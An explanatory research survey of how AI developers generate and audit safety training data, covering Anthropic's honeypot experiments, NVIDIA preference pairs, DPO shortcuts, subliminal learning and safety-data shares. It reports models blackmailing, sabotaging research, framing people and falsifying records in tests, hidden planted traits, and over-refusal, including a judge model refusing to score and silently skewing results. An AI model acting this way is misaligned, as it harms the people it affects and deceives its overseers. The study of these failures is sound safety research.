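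The team generated 30 instructions and trained each of three models with three of them, whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful answers after training, with no matching rise in over-refusal. Three instructions per model is a small sample, but measuring the flip rate takes little enough compute to do before a large training run.

Fu and colleagues also train without stored answers. The model being trained writes an answer without guidance, and a frozen copy that has the guidance computes probabilities for each next token. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The two sets of probabilities differ most within the first ten tokens, where an answer usually turns into either a refusal or compliance. Most of the correction therefore falls there, whereas ordinary fine-tuning gives every token of a stored answer equal weight.

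In their tests, this method balanced safety and reasoning better than stored answers from the model itself or answers from an external model, but it is slow. When Lee and colleagues tried a similar method on the smallest Qwen3 model, training took 37.2 hours, compared with about three hours for generating guided answers and training on them. The slower method improved the combined safety score only from 29.7% to 28.9% (lower is better) and the reasoning score only from 44.0% to 45.7%.

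### Anthropic's experiment on answer quality

Most of this research concerns whether a model refuses a user's request. Kutasov and colleagues studied misconduct by the model itself, using honeypots in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

The team first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test and used a model judge to remove every transcript in which the assistant misbehaved. It then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, some 30 million tokens, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in RL worked even less well. The researchers believe that this model, like Claude at the time, was a poor judge of proper conduct in such situations.

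They then generated answers to the scenarios with a short text added to the system prompt, and again kept only those in which the assistant behaved well. They tested six texts, on deference to human decisions, transparency, respect for norms, honesty, uncertainty and how to respond to unjust rules, and a seventh that combined them. The combined text worked best. It describes an assistant that admits uncertainty, opposes deception and argues openly against rules it finds unjust, but leaves the final decision to humans. Training on the resulting answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

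Published excerpts show how unguided and guided answers differ. In an unguided answer, an AI system that assesses damaged boats considers sabotaging a rival system. It weighs its goals at length, then rejects sabotage in two sentences, mainly because it would compromise its integrity and might create new risks. In a guided answer, an AI system has the opportunity to alter performance data to avoid an unfair comparison. It recognizes that this would be falsifying records, acknowledges that the comparison is unfair, and plans to document the problem and object through proper channels. A judge that checks only whether the assistant misbehaved would accept both answers.

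Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from good conduct accompanied by good reasons than from good conduct alone. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, since the results were similar when every set contained 8,000 transcripts. But the injection may have changed the answers' length, tone and chosen action as well as their reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered.

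Lee and colleagues offer some independent evidence, with mixed results. They removed the private chain of thought from refusals in the training data and left the rest unchanged. The combined safety score, where lower is better, worsened from 19.1% to 33.7% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%, for the smallest Qwen3 model. Anthropic's data, by contrast, had no private chain of thought, and "reasoning" there means the explanation in the visible answer.

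Anthropic also tried leaving an instruction in the training data that urged the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, placed before well-behaved answers. Such an instruction normally makes misconduct more likely, so training on these examples teaches the model to resist it. This strengthened the effect of the training.

### How Anthropic writes "difficult advice"

The most efficient dataset in the study contains no honeypots. It is the collection of users' ethical dilemmas, which Anthropic calls "difficult advice". In many of them, breaking a rule or avoiding oversight would help the user achieve a reasonable goal. The team produced the examples in six steps:

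1. It divided Claude's constitution into sections that separate prompts could address.
2. Claude invented scenarios with fairly high stakes, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Claude drafted a prompt for each scenario.
4. Claude revised the draft to sound more like a real user.
5. Claude answered the prompt with a relevant part of the constitution temporarily in its system prompt.
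6. A new instance of Claude read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

Claude Sonnet 4 did this work because it behaved better on such prompts than the more capable Claude Opus 4. The researchers then left out individual steps, a test known as ablation:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in honeypot tests |
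|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Honeypot scenarios, filtered by a judge | 15% |
| Honeypot scenarios, best injection, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Honeypot scenarios, best injection, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without prompt rewriting (step 4) | 2% |
| Difficult advice without answer rewriting (step 6) | 19% |

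The full set matched the largest honeypot set with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Nearly all of the benefit disappeared without the final rewrite. The unrevised answers also came from a model with the constitution in its system prompt, so injection alone was not enough here, although it had worked well for the honeypot scenarios. This is possibly because the honeypot data closely resembled the test, while advice to a user does not. The model may therefore be able to apply such advice to its own conduct only if the answer makes the underlying principle clear.

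In the finished answer to the power-grid example, the assistant declines to set a single limit on what automated defences may do without approval, and explains that the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are responsible for its safety. It then suggests finding out why an earlier automated response cut off thousands of customers, allowing immediate action only where the effects are small and reversible, and speeding up the approval process. Training on this answer gives the model an example of why human oversight is worth some delay.

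Step 6 resembles the critique and revision in Constitutional AI, but the reviewer uses the relevant section of a long document instead of one short principle drawn at random. This step adds another generation for every example. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could combine some steps, perhaps including the first answer and its revision.

### NVIDIA's preference pairs and response policies

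Preference training also needs a worse answer for each prompt, and that answer determines what the model learns to avoid. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model with 31.6 billion parameters, describes pairs that penalise opposite mistakes:

| Prompt | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe answer written under safety instructions | An answer with harmful content |
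| Safe | An ordinary, helpful answer | A needless refusal |

The second row stops a reward model from scoring perfectly by always preferring refusals. NVIDIA obtained some of the harmful answers with adversarial wording, and found others by prompting models directly and running a safety classifier on the results. It produced needless refusals by wrapping safe prompts in an instruction to refuse.

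Five open models wrote candidate answers for pairs made up of a better and a worse answer. Filters allowed only safe answers as the better one, and only unsafe answers or over-refusals as the worse one. NVIDIA then picked one pair per prompt at random and used the pairs to train a reward model, which compares two answers in writing before scoring them. Training included each pair in both orders so that the reward model wouldn't favour whichever answer came first. During RL, the assistant learned from the reward model's scores, not directly from the pairs.

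For the SFT stage, NVIDIA generated its answers to harmful prompts using similar temporary instructions, which varied by subject. For prompts about self-harm, for example, the template encouraged the model to mention suicide-prevention helplines.

NVIDIA made these choices explicit in 2026 with Nemotron 3 Super, the next model in the family. Before a model writes anything, the pipeline assigns each prompt a response policy, which specifies the kind of answer it should get. The pipeline selects the policy using the prompt's category of harm, other recorded details, and small classifiers that detect signs such as a risk of self-harm, the targeting of a demographic group, or hidden instructions. The policy may call for supportive resources, a refusal with a brief explanation, or an answer to only the harmless part of the request.

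A model then writes a short chain of thought that identifies why the prompt may be unsafe and what limits apply. It writes the final answer from this reasoning, and a classifier removes anything unsafe. NVIDIA adapted this process from deliberative alignment. Separating the decision from the writing should make answers more consistent and easier to correct, since a developer can change a policy and regenerate only the answers it affects. It also makes the first classification more important, because if the pipeline assigns a refusal to a harmless prompt, the model may write a polished refusal that contains nothing unsafe for the classifier to remove.

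### Do answers from several models help or hurt?

NVIDIA used five models to make its answers more varied. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that this kind of variety can make a model less safe. They fine-tuned six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on general and safety data, then trained each with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of answers to the same 10,000 safety prompts. Only the source of the answers changed. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 harmful prompts, as judged by GPT-4o.

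| Source of the preference pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers from the model itself, ranked by a reward model | 16% | 14% |
| Both from a pool of 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 30% | 22% |
| Both from a pool of six similar models, ranked by a reward model | 26% | 28% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 27% | 26% |
| GPT-4o's answer marked better, the model's own marked worse | 56% | 54% |
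| A larger open model's answer marked better, the model's own marked worse | 50% | 55% |
| A human-preferred answer marked better, the model's own marked worse | 64% | 57% |

Pairs from the model itself gave the lowest rate for all six models, though sometimes by only two or three prompts in a hundred. The gap was much larger between pairs whose two answers came from the same source or pool and pairs whose better answer always came from a different source than the worse one.

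The DPO loss suggests why. For each pair, it is:

loss = −log σ(β × (c − r))

Here c is the logarithm of how much more likely the better answer has become since training began, r is the same quantity for the worse answer, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls whenever c grows relative to r, so if GPT-4o wrote every better answer, the model can reduce the loss by writing more like GPT-4o and less like itself, without learning anything about harm.

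Wang and colleagues found signs of this shortcut. When GPT-4o wrote the better answer in each pair, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell the better answers from the worse ones almost perfectly. When the model being trained wrote both answers, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for the two groups overlapped. Training on pairs that were moderately easy to separate produced the safest models. Pairs whose answers were too alike probably carried little information about safety.

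The team could not identify the misleading feature. In one test, the attack success rate was 51% at first, 49% after the researchers matched the average lengths of the two sides, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they matched the answers' relevance to the prompt. Some of the damage may also have come from mislabelled pairs, because when a pair included an outside answer, no reward model checked that it was the safer one.

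The result seems specific to safety. When the researchers repeated the comparison with general prompts, scores on tests of knowledge and common sense were similar for every source. They did not report over-refusal rates, so the models trained on their own answers may have been safer partly because they refused more.

Later studies support parts of this finding, but none of them repeats the full comparison:

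- **Supervised fine-tuning.** Lee and colleagues' guided self-generation had the best combined safety score in six of seven models, and STAR-1 won in the other. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that leaving self-generated answers out of the training data cost a model some of its general reasoning.
- **Unintended traits.** *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined Olmo 3 7B, whose tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts more than doubled after DPO. Pairs that set a strong model's answers against a weak model's produced more of this behaviour than pairs chosen by a GPT judge.
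- **A failure with self-generated pairs.** *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports DPO on a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1 billion parameters, using pairs from the model itself. The model learned to tell the two sides apart almost perfectly, but continued to comply with harmful requests. The dataset was small and the habit of complying was strong.

For general-purpose training of Olmo 3, however, Ettinger and colleagues found that a large contrast between the better and worse answers was critical to improving benchmark scores. They deliberately paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. This contrast in quality can teach a model to solve problems better. In safety training, a model can learn differences in writing style instead of the intended lesson, and a falling training loss won't show that this has happened.

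Anthropic's difficult-advice data doesn't show whether the choice of model to write the answers affects the result, because Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the answers and was trained on them. Nobody has published the same pipeline with another company's model writing the answers.

For preference pairs, the evidence favours starting with answers from the model being trained. Developers who want more variety can have every model contribute both preferred and rejected answers, as NVIDIA did, so that the better answer can't be identified just by which model wrote it. They can also run Wang and colleagues' linear classifier on the pairs before training. If it separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly, the model being trained may learn the same shortcut.

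## What faults do generated datasets have, and how are they found?

A model can learn a bad habit from a generated dataset even when every example passes its individual checks. Some faults are in the proportions of the whole dataset. Others come from the model that wrote the answers or the judge that filtered them.

### Patterns across a whole dataset

In 2026, Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic conversations that demonstrated good traits. One trait was "appropriate agency", and in its examples the assistant asked for clarification when a user's question left out something important. Every example looked reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

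According to the researchers, too many examples of the form "if X, do Y" teach a model to always do Y. Here, X is a vague question and Y is a request for clarification. If every question in the data is vague, a model that always asks for clarification predicts the training answers as well as one that first judges whether it needs to, and always asking is easier to learn.

If a dataset contains no clear questions with direct answers, training on it does nothing to correct a model that asks for clarification on such questions. Suppose these questions make up a share c of the data, and the model asks for clarification on them with probability p. This mistake adds roughly c × −ln(1 − p) to the average loss per example. If c is zero, the term is zero however large p is. If c is 10% and p is 95%, the term is about 0.3, and training can reduce it by lowering p. Ordinary conversations contain many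 clear questions with direct answers, which is one reason to mix them with synthetic data.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced a similar fault in Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers released all of its training data. Its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning prompts include about 11,000 that teach the model to push back against users, for instance by rejecting false premises. About 250 of these ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The trained model correctly rejects such questions, but if a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it wrongly replies that he did not.

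Those 250 examples are fewer than 3 in 10,000. A pattern can evidently be rare in a dataset and still shape the model if it dominates among prompts of one form. The team then trained models with fewer of the false questions, or with added questions about real inventions, paired with correct answers. Both changes made the models deny true facts less often, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

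In the same way, a model can learn to refuse requests because of their surface features. Murray and colleagues built SURF, a tool that searches for prompts on which a model behaves inappropriately. They used it to find that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. Anthropic does not publish Claude's training data, so outsiders can only guess at the cause.

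### The three-pass check

A reviewer who reads one conversation at a time can't see that a quarter of them open the same way. Google DeepMind therefore built a check that runs at the end of each round of generation and looks at many conversations together:

1. **Scan.** A model reads several batches of transcripts and lists the patterns of structure, rhetoric or behaviour that recur within each batch.
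2. **Cluster.** The pipeline merges duplicates and keeps only the patterns that turned up in more than one scan.
3. **Count.** A model judge looks for each remaining pattern in a larger sample, and counts both loose matches and unmistakable ones.

The team used this check to investigate a model that had done worse on a test about delusions. In the test, the model plays a therapist, and another model plays a client who tries to get the therapist to confirm delusional beliefs. Using the check, the team found that too many training answers began by validating the user's feelings. They suspected that opening this way makes a model accept the user's account uncritically.

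To find out, they removed the answers with emotionally validating openings and retrained the model. In a separate run, they removed answers whose first sentence directly agreed or disagreed with the user's premise. Each pattern had appeared in more than 20% of the data. Emotional validation fell from 26% to 20% of the model's answers in the first run, and direct openings fell from 52% to 41% in the second. Both filtered models had about the same delusion scores as the model trained on the full synthetic set, and all three did much better than a model trained without synthetic data.

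On this evidence, something other than the validating openings weakened the model. A developer who looked only at test scores would have noticed neither habit. Filtering reduced each habit by only about a fifth. The rest may come from milder examples that the judge did not count, or from other data in the mix.

The check works on documents as well as conversations. In generated texts about Gemini, it found a stock plot in which a character criticises the model, then suddenly decides that the model was right all along. The team now instructs the generator to avoid this plot. A pattern has to appear in more than one scan, so the check is better at finding common patterns and could easily miss a group as small as Tülu 3's 250 questions about inventions.

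### Working backwards from a strange answer

Small groups of examples are easier to find after training, when the search can start from the model's mistakes. Murray and colleagues' second tool, TURF, first has a model describe every training prompt and answer in short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". Given a bad answer, TURF selects the phrases that best describe the fault and finds the 1,000 most similar phrases among the training answers. It then counts which features the prompts for those answers share. If one of the most common features also occurs in the prompt that led to the bad answer, that feature is the likely trigger.

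Tülu 3 sometimes writes code that nobody asked for when a question uses elaborate language. TURF linked 831 of the 1,000 closest matches to prompts with formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

AI agents can search a full training corpus for faults. In *No Second Run* (2026), agents noticed three odd patterns in a model's replies to greetings and common questions, wrote detectors for them, and searched all 1,053 subsets of the training data. They traced the matches through six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages and found three separate defects. After one of these findings, the team strengthened a filter that had let through synthetic examples written to a fixed template.

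Another method works without access to the training data or a known fault to look for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, before and after fine-tuning, using only the first few tokens of random text. Adding the difference to the model's activations makes it produce text similar to its fine-tuning data. The paper shows this for narrow datasets, and a safety dataset mixed with ordinary conversations would probably leave a fainter trace.

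### Why deleting the suspect examples may not help

In experiments described in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, deleting the examples behind a fault did little to fix it. The experiments covered two unwanted behaviours that Gemini 3 Flash had after SFT. It doubted that the year was really 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

The team took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3 and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different models' answers to them. Both behaviours appeared after training on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not after training on the original Olmo answers, which came from two other companies' models.

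The researchers then changed only some of the answers. For date confusion, they chose the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date, and for blackmail, they chose the 540 that involved role-play. Gemini's answers to the chosen prompts were enough to produce the behaviour, even when all the other answers were Olmo's. Replacing only those answers with Olmo's in an otherwise Gemini-written set removed the behaviour. Deleting the same prompts from the Gemini-written set had almost no effect.

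DeepMind does not know exactly why. After deletion, the model may still learn the trait from milder examples elsewhere in Gemini's answers, whereas a replacement gives it something different to imitate. If so, developers should have another model rewrite suspect answers instead of discarding them, although the replacements may bring unwanted traits of their own. It can take very few answers to pass on a trait. Blackmail increased when the team added Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, to the Olmo data.

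### Subliminal learning

A trait can even pass between models through data that has no visible connection with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, set out the usual experiment:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt such as "You love owls."
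2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, and a filter discards any answer that contains anything else.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers without showing it the system prompt.
4. Asked for its favourite animal, the student often says it is the owl.

Apart from the choice of task, this is the same procedure as system-prompt injection. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, explain how numbers can carry a preference. Let s* be the teacher's hidden prompt, and let s be any prompt that someone might give the original model to help it predict the teacher's answers. Averaged over many answers, the prediction loss is:

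loss(s) = H + KL(p(· | s*) ‖ p(· | s))

H measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are and does not depend on s. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when s equals s*, so no other prompt can fit the data better than the one that produced it. The owl prompt changes the probability of each number only slightly. A reader would not notice the change in any single list, but thousands of lists together contain enough information to identify the prompt. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, which real datasets only approximate.

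Researchers disagree about when a student picks up the trait. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student must share a base model, but Feng and colleagues observed weak transfer between different base models. In a related effect called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions and a filter removes any mention of its preference, yet the preference passes between different models more readily. Later investigators attribute this transfer to subtle traces left in the text, which people and model judges can often spot.

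The training method also affects how strongly a teacher model's traits transfer to a student. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. After full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. It did so 87% of the time after training with the smallest version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a compact add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The method that restricts how far a model can change therefore led to more transfer, though developers might expect it to protect the model. Using more distinct examples also strengthened the transfer, but repeating a small set did not have the same effect.

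The trait can be present in the data even when the student shows no sign of it. Two Llama 3 models barely changed under the standard procedure, but they acquired the hidden preference from the same datasets when Hu and colleagues either added 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. Training one student and finding nothing wrong is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

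Hu and colleagues' detection method, SALVE, searches directly for the hidden prompt. It keeps the model fixed and learns a string of vectors that, in place of the system prompt, makes the dataset as predictable as possible. It then has the model put those vectors into words and builds the prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data. The resulting prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, while seven standard prompt-optimisation methods never did.

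SALVE also worked on real preference data. The researchers took a public collection of about 740,000 pairs and selected 25,000 that fitted a hidden prompt, in one case about flattering users and in another about wanting to harm people. SALVE recovered prompts that reflected the trait for almost every model they tried. It recovered generic prompts from randomly chosen pairs. But all the datasets in the study had a trait planted on purpose. A single recovered prompt may also describe only the strongest effect in a dataset, and it can include invented details, such as disapproval of carbohydrates.

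Neither of DeepMind's two behaviours looks like a case of subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do not share the starting point it requires. Safety pipelines that train a model on its own answers do meet this requirement. The model has no new traits to pass to itself by default, but temporary guidance while it writes the answers could introduce one. If the guidance made the model timid as well as safe, training on those answers might still pass on the timidity, even after a filter had removed every visible sign of it.

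### When the judge fails

Most of these checks depend on a model judge, and a judge can fail without raising an error. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, the report on the small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes one case. The team used Claude to score answers on a general benchmark that included six safety questions. Claude refused to score two of the six, whatever the tested model had answered. The software averaged only the scores it received, so the result appeared to cover all six questions but was based on four.

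The interface that delivers Claude's output treats a refusal as a normal response, so the run continued. The researchers searched their earlier reports and found the same gap in all eight that used this benchmark. They now print the number of scored questions beside each average and count the judge's refusals separately.

The same failure could do more damage in a data filter. A pipeline that keeps only examples with a passing score would drop, without notice, prompts on the most sensitive subjects, which safety data needs to cover. To catch this, developers can compare the number of examples sent to the judge in each category with the number of scores returned.

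Judges also make mistakes when they do answer. The Manacá team cites a study in which changing the judge's instructions shifted the measured rate of harmful answers by up to 24.2 percentage points. Simpler automatic checks can be wrong too. The team's rule for recognising refusals classed 6 of the final model's 218 answers to harmful prompts as failures to refuse. The researchers read those six and found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure.

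### Why clean data may not dilute bad data

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so even a judge that works as intended can miss harmful data. Bad examples that a screen misses sometimes have little effect in a large, otherwise clean dataset. In one earlier study of subliminal learning, drawing a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost stopped the bias from transferring.

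Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make a student model show a behavior it did not pick up from the generated data alone. They told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

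Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. The number task and the name Michael always occur together in the original 5,000 examples, so the student could learn to associate German with either one. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The effect disappeared when the team replaced the clean lists with general instruction data.

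In an experiment on misaligned answers, the increase was smaller, from 6.7% to 15.7% under a particular system prompt, with no clear change under an ordinary one. The language-model experiments used only two small models and mostly LoRA, so the effect may not occur in large-scale training. Still, developers who test each data source separately could miss a fault that appears only in the mixture. Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as distinctive templates, before combining datasets, but they have not tested this.

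### The case for paying people

Since many of these faults come from having models write the data, some people argue for paying humans to write it. *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that model-written documents are less diverse than real text and have a recognisable style. It proposes hiring scholars and moral thinkers from different traditions to explain in detail how they would handle hard situations, and paying them enough to get their best work. It also suggests having them play the assistant in long recorded conversations, which would be quicker than writing essays.

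DeepMind found that two stock openings each appeared in more than a fifth of its data, which supports the complaint about style. Human-written data would also avoid a teacher model's hidden traits, provided that the writers did not use a model to help them. But the post offers no experiment, so it is unclear whether such data would produce a better-behaved model. Human answers would also have an unfamiliar style, a drawback they share with answers from another model.

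The main objection to having people write the dataset is cost. The post suggests a dataset of perhaps two gigabytes or more. Two gigabytes of plain English text is about 330 million words, at six characters per word including the space. Assuming a careful writer finishes 500 words an hour and earns $50 an hour, the work would take about 670,000 hours and cost about $33 million. A model priced at $10 per million tokens could draft the same amount for about $5,000. People would also have to redo much of the work whenever the developer changed its principles.

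The objection is weaker for smaller datasets. Anthropic's "difficult advice" set contained 3 million tokens, or roughly 2 million words. On the same assumptions, people could write that much in 4,000 hours for about $200,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

Paid experts could also criticise and rewrite models' first drafts for the hardest prompts. Google DeepMind advises teams with limited budgets to reserve their best models for this step, because a model that thoroughly rewrites a poor answer can produce a better one than it would in a single attempt.

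## How much of the training mix should be safety data?

Developers of open models differ widely in how much safety data they use. It makes up about 12% of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples in one recipe and less than 0.02% in another. Experimental results explain some of this difference. A few hundred examples can teach a small model to refuse many plainly worded harmful requests, but teaching it to refuse disguised ones takes many more, and training on refusals without harmless examples soon makes a model overcautious.

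### Counts and shares

The mixture share of safety data is the fraction of training examples, or of training tokens, that comes from safety sources. For s safety examples and g general ones, it is:

share = s ÷ (s + g)

The same number of examples can make up very different shares of a training mix. 1,000 general examples are half of a mix that also has 1,000 safety examples, but only a tenth of one that has 9,000. The number of safety examples limits how many different situations they can cover, while their share determines how much of the training pushes the model towards the answers in them rather than towards everything else it has to learn.

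Safety data can make up a much smaller share of the tokens than of the examples because refusals are short. If 4% of the examples are safety examples with 150-token answers and the rest are reasoning problems with 3,000-token answers, safety data supplies only 0.2% of the answer tokens. Whether this matters depends on how the training software averages the loss. If it averages within each example first, every example has equal weight, but if it averages over all tokens, a long maths solution outweighs a short refusal. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the Llama-based model Tülu 3, describes a popular software library that did one or the other depending on how it split up a batch. The team switched to summing the loss over tokens, which gives every token equal weight.

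Changing the share of safety data in a training mix also changes the amount of safety data, general data, or both. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) compares a set of 5,457 safety examples with a mix that adds 30,000 general examples, which makes the dataset more than six times as large. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) keeps the total at 10,000 examples and replaces general examples with safety ones, so both counts change. Other researchers add safety examples to a fixed set of general data, so they can't tell whether an effect comes from the larger number of safety examples or their larger share.

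### Safety data in open recipes

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a third open recipe, for an NVIDIA model built mainly for mathematics and coding. The table adds up the safety collections in each model's SFT data.

| Model | Safety examples | All SFT examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 110,983 | 939,344 | 11.8% |
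| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | 86,224 | 2,253,916 | 3.8% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (2026) | about 4,000 | about 26.6 million | 0.015% |

Olmo 3 Instruct has about as many safety examples as Tülu 3, but their share of the mix is less than half as large because the rest of the data more than doubled. The Olmo team largely reused Tülu 3's safety prompts and added far more chat, code, logic puzzles and tool use. The lower share therefore seems to be a side effect of that growth, not the result of a test showing that 5% is enough.

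Only some of these examples teach refusal. In Olmo 3 Instruct, 49,965 come from WildJailbreak, whose prompts are about half harmless. Another 49,373 come from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. The remaining 10,957 come from CoCoNot, which covers requests a model shouldn't simply go along with, including some that are merely incomplete or impossible to answer. The share of outright refusals in the mix must therefore be well below 5.1%.

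Yang and colleagues took their 4,000 safety examples from the data for Nemotron 3 Nano. They give no overall total, but their counts for each subject add up to about 26.6 million examples, so about one in every 6,700 was a safety example. Their main results include no safety tests, so it is unclear whether 4,000 examples were enough.

Researchers often experiment with much larger shares than these. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* treats 15% as a realistic figure for a production model, and the default mix in *Safety Mid-Training* is half safety data. Results from such mixes may not hold when the share is 5%, let alone 0.015%.

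### Adding safety examples to a fixed general set

The idea that a few per cent is enough goes back to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). They started with 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, or 0.5% to 9.1% of the mix. They made these from a sample of questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 reworded the questions as instructions and wrote safe replies, mostly refusals, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They fine-tuned two LLaMA models and a Falcon model, with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

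The answers became less harmful with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the training mix) reduced harm substantially. General ability didn't suffer. On one reading-comprehension test, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored between 76.9% and 77.3% regardless of how much safety data was in the mix. But the model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues suspected this happened because the training data had too few harmless requests that sound alarming.

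Their result has become a rule of thumb. In 2026, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cited it as evidence that when about 5% of the examples are refusals, a model often responds safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. The original experiment was narrower than that suggests:

- It tested direct requests, not ones disguised by adversarial framing.
- The wording of the training prompts mattered. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I…?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…") than models trained on instructions did.
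- The researchers did not know whether larger models would need more examples.
- The general data stayed at 20,000 examples throughout, so the benefit could have come from having 500 safety examples, whatever their share, or from a share of 2.4%.

Models need more safety data to handle disguised requests. The WildJailbreak experiments described earlier showed that a model needs plain and adversarial prompts, both harmful and harmless. *WildTeaming at Scale* also varied the amount of this data and concluded that the amount matters for robust safety. Adding WildJailbreak to a general mix improved the model's score on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, by 85.1% relative to the older Tülu 2 mix.

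The two results are compatible. Direct requests for harmful help are much alike, so a model can learn to recognise them from a few hundred examples, but disguised requests vary far more. The datasets also differ in composition. Nearly all the safety data that Bianchi and colleagues added taught the model to refuse, whereas WildJailbreak adds a harmless request with a full answer for almost every refusal, which limits over-refusal as the dataset grows.

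### The cost to other skills

Another way to measure the value of safety data is to remove it. The Tülu 3 team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the full SFT mix, then trained another without the three safety collections. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Full mix | No safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| Average of the 11 other tests | 57.1 | 56.5 |
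| School maths problems | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| Code | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| Following precise instructions | 72.8 | 71.0 |

None of the 11 other scores changed by more than 1.9 points, and some of those changes may be noise. The team calls its safety data "orthogonal" to the rest, meaning it affects safety and little else. But the experiment compares only 11.8% safety data with none, so it doesn't show which share is best.

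The model trained without safety data still scored 74.7 on safety, presumably because ordinary data contains some refusals. Tülu 3's general mix includes 100,000 real conversations in which GPT-4 wrote the answers, and GPT-4 declines harmful requests. Bianchi and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in Guanaco, which was trained on volunteers' conversations with no dedicated safety set. Guanaco gave unsafe answers to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 for their LLaMA model with no added safety data. Nemotron-Cascade 2 may benefit too, since other models wrote answers to millions of its chat prompts, some of which came from real users. A recipe's labelled safety share can therefore understate how much a model learns about refusing from the data.

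General data can also weaken refusal. In Tülu 3, removing the real GPT-4 conversations but keeping the safety collections raised the safety score slightly, from 93.1 to 95.2.

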